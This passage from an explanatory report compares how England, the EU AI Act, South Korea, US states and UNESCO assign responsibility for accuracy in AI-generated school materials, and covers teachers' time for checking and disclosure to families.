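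The government can also set conditions when it pays for a product. The UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* requires bidders' tools to match the national curriculum, a requirement missing from the product standards. The tools could eventually reach 450,000 pupils a year. The government has also spent £3 million on a library of curricula, mark schemes and similar documents that developers can use to ground their models. Both measures address the content of materials, though neither guarantees a correct answer key.

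### The EU regulates marking more than writing

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the relevant law, which lists four uses in education:

- deciding who is admitted to a school, college or course, or which one they attend;
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the results steer their learning;
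- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can get access to;
- monitoring students for cheating during tests.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include writing learning materials. Limante (2026) explains in slides on the Act that a system is high-risk only if it is intended for one of the listed uses. A tool that writes a fractions test for a teacher would therefore normally not be high-risk, but a tool that marks the test normally would be.

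The difference matters because the supplier of a high-risk system must achieve a suitable level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions. The supplier must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. A school that uses the system has to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. The Act's accuracy duty applies if a pupil gets a low mark because the marking software misread 5/8, but probably not if she gets it because another tool put 4/12 in the answer key.

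Adaptive software is harder to classify. A program that marks a pupil's answer and uses it to choose her next exercise evaluates learning in order to steer it, which is on the list. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and software that builds a detailed picture of each pupil's abilities may well do that.

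Skadden, a law firm, notes that regulators may infer a product's intended use from its advertising and technical documents. A "quiz writer" could therefore count as high-risk, despite its modest name, if the supplier advertises that it places pupils in the right ability group.

These points come partly from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* cautions that the guidelines will not be binding even when final, and that there is no timetable for adopting them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

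The EU has postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date given in Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026). Until then, even a tool that marks exams does not have to meet the Act's high-risk accuracy requirements.

### South Korea's approved textbooks

In 2023, South Korea's government announced that AI digital textbooks would be at the centre of classroom learning. Publishers prepared lessons and exercises to fit the national curriculum, and software assessed each student and picked suitable work. The textbooks went through state approval, as printed ones do.

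| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | The National Assembly voted to class the books as "educational materials", which schools need not adopt |
| January 2025 | The acting president vetoed the bill |
| March 2025 | Some year groups began using the books in English, mathematics and computing |
| 4 August 2025 | Under a new government, the Assembly again voted to remove their textbook status |

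Most schools did not adopt the AI textbooks, even with official approval. The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Digital Textbook Prevention Act' Proposed* reports adoption in the 30% range in the first half of 2025. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) reports that the ministry had already dropped plans for AI textbooks in Korean and home economics and delayed those for social studies and science until 2027.

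Yoo's *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters* (2025) reports that supporters of the August vote argued the government had launched the project too hastily. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* (2025) describes technical failures and growing public opposition after one semester. Rest of World, a technology news site, reported in October 2025 that users had also complained of factual inaccuracies and extra work. None of these reports counts the errors, so they can't show whether the books were less accurate than printed ones.

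Opponents said the change wasted large investments and damaged the country's ambitions in AI. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) reports that publishers warned of layoffs. The Asia Business Daily quotes Hwang Geunsik, who chaired a committee of textbook developers, as saying that the country should first find out whether the books worked. He had a commercial interest in keeping them, but his argument is good, because one semester of partial use with technical problems could not show much about learning either way.

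The Korea Herald's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025) reports that the Assembly's new definition limits textbooks to printed books and e-books, and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology". The definition therefore depends on the kind of product. An AI-written paragraph in an approved e-book could apparently still be part of a textbook, while a lesson written entirely by teachers could not if adaptive software delivered it.

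South Korea's experience is weak evidence about text that a model writes on demand, such as a chatbot's answers, because officials could read the lessons in an adaptive textbook before approving it.

### American states and UNESCO

American states tend to require schools to have an AI policy but prescribe little of its content. A 2024 Tennessee law requires school boards to adopt policies on how students and teachers use AI for teaching and assignments. Ohio gave its public school districts until July 2026 to adopt an AI policy. Neither law sets a standard of accuracy for generated materials, so one district could require teachers to solve every generated problem before using it, while another could only advise them to use good judgement.

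UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, cannot impose rules, but its *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* (2023) recommends a minimum age of 13 for using AI chatbots independently. It also gives separate duties to the companies that provide AI tools, the institutions that adopt them and the people who use them. Institutions should check that a tool suits its educational purpose before they adopt it, so the first check does not fall to the teacher. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* describes similar voluntary advice for European teachers, which emphasises transparency and human oversight.

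### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

| | Supplier | School | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: worksheet tool | Tests it, supports its claims, handles complaints | Sets its own rules, shares final responsibility | Checks accuracy and suitability |
| England: pupil chatbot | Also filters, keeps records and limits ready answers | Supervises use, reviews filtering every year | Sees reports, often after the conversation |
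| EU: high-risk system, from December 2027 | Achieves and declares suitable accuracy | Appoints trained people to oversee it | Oversees it if appointed |
| EU: worksheet tool | Marks its output as generated | No specific duty to check | No specific duty to check |
| South Korea: approved textbook, early 2025 | Submitted it for state approval | Chose whether to adopt it | Decided how to teach with it |

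There is a good argument for making teachers responsible for mistakes in AI-generated materials. They know the class, choose what to hand out, and already answer for worksheets they copy from a book or a website. If only the supplier were responsible, teachers would have less reason to read a worksheet before using it.

But the supplier is often better placed to prevent a mistake. It can correct a wrong answer key once for every user, while each teacher would have to find the error herself. A supplier also has less reason to look for such mistakes if its customers are responsible for them. Schools can partly make up for this in their contracts, for example by requiring the supplier to publish error rates, correct reported faults within a week and tell every school that used the faulty item. A large group of schools is much more likely to get such terms than a single primary school.

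### Time for the checking

Teachers in England must check AI-generated materials but get no extra hours for it. In schools run by local authorities, teachers are entitled to time for planning, preparation and assessment equal to at least 10% of their timetabled teaching time. For someone who teaches 22 hours a week, this is 2 hours 12 minutes. Teachers in the Aila trial spent longer than that each week preparing lessons and resources, even with the tool, and they also had marking to do.

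Suppose each of a school's 40 teachers generates two 20-item worksheets a week and spends 13 minutes checking each worksheet. The checking takes more than 17 hours a week in total, roughly half of a full-time job. A head teacher who doesn't timetable those hours is relying on teachers to do the checking in the evening or skip it.

Governments have put more money into training. South Korea planned to spend $760 million over three years on training teachers to use digital technology, according to World Education Blog. Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reports that a consultancy will write national standards for how teachers in England should use AI. Tes' *DfE sets out how schools can 'safely' use AI* reports that school leaders' unions welcomed earlier guidance that told teachers to always check AI output for accuracy, but wanted more investment. Training may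 help teachers find errors faster, but they still need time to check.

### Telling students and parents

Students and parents often have no right to know that a worksheet came from AI. In its 2023 paper, the Department for Education urged schools to be open with pupils when AI tools process their personal data. That covers a system that analyses a pupil's essays, but not a generated worksheet that contains no personal data. Under the 2026 standards, a chatbot should describe its function and avoid phrases such as "I think", which helps pupils recognise that they are using software.

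The EU's rules go a little further. Suppliers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes such text to inform the public about matters of public interest must generally disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This disclosure rule would not normally apply to a fractions worksheet.

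Requiring a notice on every worksheet made with AI help could soon become pointless. If most teachers use AI for at least a question or two, nearly every worksheet would carry the same notice, and parents would stop reading it. Disclosure is more useful when people can act on it. A parent who knows that no teacher has seen her son's practice exercises might look at a few herself, or at least take him seriously when he says the answer key is wrong.

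The EU's hidden marks can't identify AI-generated material once it is printed. If a teacher pastes a generated exercise into her own template and photocopies it, the copies may carry no sign of where the exercise came from.
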